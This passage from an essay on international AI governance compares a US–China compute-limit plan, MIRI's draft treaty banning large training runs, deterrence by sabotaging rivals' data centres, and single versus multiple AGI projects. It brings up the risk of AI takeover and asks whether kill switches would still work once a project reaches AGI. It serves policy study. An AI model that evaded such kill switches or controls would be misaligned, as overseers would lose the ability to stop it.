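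As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would be hard to reconcile with the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced in November 2026, under which neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Davidson tentatively prefers to limit the number of chips and let software improve slowly, which would also do more to preserve the current balance of AI power. On this view, Plan A greatly reduces the danger of an AI takeover but makes it more likely that China ends up dominant.

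Kokotajlo's interview gives a 5 to 20 percent probability that governments adopt something like Plan A. Friedman cites an estimate from the project that an agreement would have about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose the plan because they would become more powerful without it.

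### A treaty to stop both sides

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several existing models exceed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The halt could last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend).

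An Executive Council would oversee the treaty. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states could join later. With only two members, neither could outvote the other. The council would mostly administer mutual limits, but the approval of medium-sized training runs would give each country some say over the other's projects, which is a limited form of shared control.

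The ceiling on training would not be enough by itself, because better methods achieve more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At that rate, a developer could match it within the legal limit after about 15 months. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers.

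Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, and the United States and China could each verify compliance independently. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt its project by other means.

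The treaty could work even if the United States and China were unequal, because it would set the ceiling below what both have already reached, so neither could gain much by being ahead. But both would have to be far stronger than anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before another country reached the frontier. They expect that the two governments together could persuade or suppress everyone else.

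They admit that no government currently has the will to sign such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures that increase trust. The treaty's drawbacks include giving up the American lead, forgoing useful technology and exposing secrets to inspectors. Leaders who suspected a hidden project might also leave the treaty and try to build superintelligence first. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks trying it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down instead. The AI Futures Project expects a full halt to be less stable, because the agreement would eventually collapse and the race would resume.

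### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without a formal agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival become dominant. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could range from hacking a training run to bombing a data centre. If each state expects to be sabotaged, none has a good reason to bid for dominance.

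Several conditions have to hold. A state must notice the bid in time, be able to stop it, and prefer the risks of an attack to the risks of waiting. Its rival must believe all this too. Suppose, for illustration, that sabotage always works. Attacking is then worthwhile if

*p* × *L* ≥ *c* + *r* × *W*

Here *p* is the chance that the project would make the rival dominant, and *L* is the state's loss if it did. The attack itself causes a loss of *c* and has a chance *r* of starting a war, which would cause a further loss of *W*. If *L* is 100, *c* is 2, *W* is 80 and *r* is 10 percent, the state should attack once *p* reaches 10 percent. If *r* is 50 percent, it should wait until *p* reaches 42 percent.

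By these numbers, the state should attack on weak evidence if war seems unlikely. At the 10 percent threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit projects that would not have made anyone dominant. If war seems likely, the state should wait for much better evidence, which may arrive too late.

Good evidence could be hard to get. The critique of Plan A notes that radar can detect nuclear missiles after launch, whereas reading the warning signs of an AI takeoff would be like relying on a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, to decide whether anyone has launched. Important advances may leave no physical trace. Satellites could not have detected the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduced the computing power needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

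Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that a bid for superintelligence would need huge data centres, which are easy to see and hard to protect, and that states can spy on the people who run them. They also propose inspections, agreed steps of escalation, and data centres far from cities. A follow-up post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, adds that to gain complete power over the world, a rival would probably have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which would be hard. If that is right, states might have more time to notice the attempt. These replies are fairly strong if a project needs many new chips, but weaker if it relies on a sudden discovery made with chips it already has.

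Deterrence by sabotage relies on a balance, but a state that is far behind in AI may still be able to damage a data centre. The threat of sabotage restrains states without any pact. The follow-up post also acknowledges that states can't reliably deter terrorists and other non-state groups this way, so it recommends keeping advanced chips away from them.

The threat of sabotage might push states towards a more formal arrangement. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that would hold most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Under this plan, states would share control because each could wreck the others' separate projects. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to the claim that a balance of power leads rivals to share control, but states content with mutual threats could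 keep relying on them instead, as the nuclear powers did.

### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked in 2024 whether the West should have just one AGI project. A single project would end the race among Western developers, but they found its effect on the race with China unclear. A single project would also concentrate power, since no other Western developer could offer an alternative or resist abuses. They tentatively leaned against having only one for that reason.

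MacAskill leans the other way but accepts much of the same trade-off. In the Forethought note on Intelsat for AGI, he argues that a monopoly would reduce racing and leave more time for safety, but would also make power easier to abuse and might reduce innovation. He hopes that coalition members would check each other in place of outside competitors, because each would fear losing power to the rest. Since the United States would hold 52 percent of the vote, this hope is less convincing for everyday decisions than for major ones.

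Bostrom takes no side, but points out that when there are several companies, one can sell a harmful product that another refuses to sell. The AI Futures Project wants more companies and countries at the frontier anyway. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group describes its goal as a "peaceful, multipolar world" and argues that openness would let outsiders see which values companies put into their systems.

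Several AI projects can limit each other's power while still pushing each other to go faster. In Gan's model, adding a third racing lab made catastrophe more likely, but a common speed rule removed most of the danger. If governments can verify such a limit, several projects under it look better than one, because the limit would prevent most of the racing without giving anyone a monopoly. If governments can't verify it, a single project may be the only way to slow down, and its safety would depend on whether kill switches and founders' vetoes still worked once it had AGI.

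### Middle powers as extra poles

Countries such as Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea could try to become AI powers in their own right. Alexander doubts that any of them can do much with AI, and expects them to be little more than observers in Plan A, with access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. MacAskill sees more potential. US allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", or buy as many chips as possible and offer them only to a joint project. But they would need time to build their own capabilities, so this threat is more plausible if AGI is still many years away. Until then, their control over parts of the chip supply chain probably gives them more leverage in a negotiation than a model that lags far behind.

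A third pole could make votes matter more. Suppose the United States, China and a bloc of all other countries had votes in proportion to their computing power. With the shares from before Plan A (80, 8 and 12 percent), the United States would win every vote. With the shares for 2040 (35, 20 and 45 percent), any two could outvote the third, so China's 20 percent would count as much as the bloc's 45. But according to the critique of Plan A, neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries cast the deciding vote.

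More poles would also complicate threats. Davidson imagines that Europe has caught up and has to put its data centres in vulnerable places. If some are within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States can't stop a European bid for superintelligence without China's help. China and Europe could even make such a bid together, and the United States couldn't prevent it.
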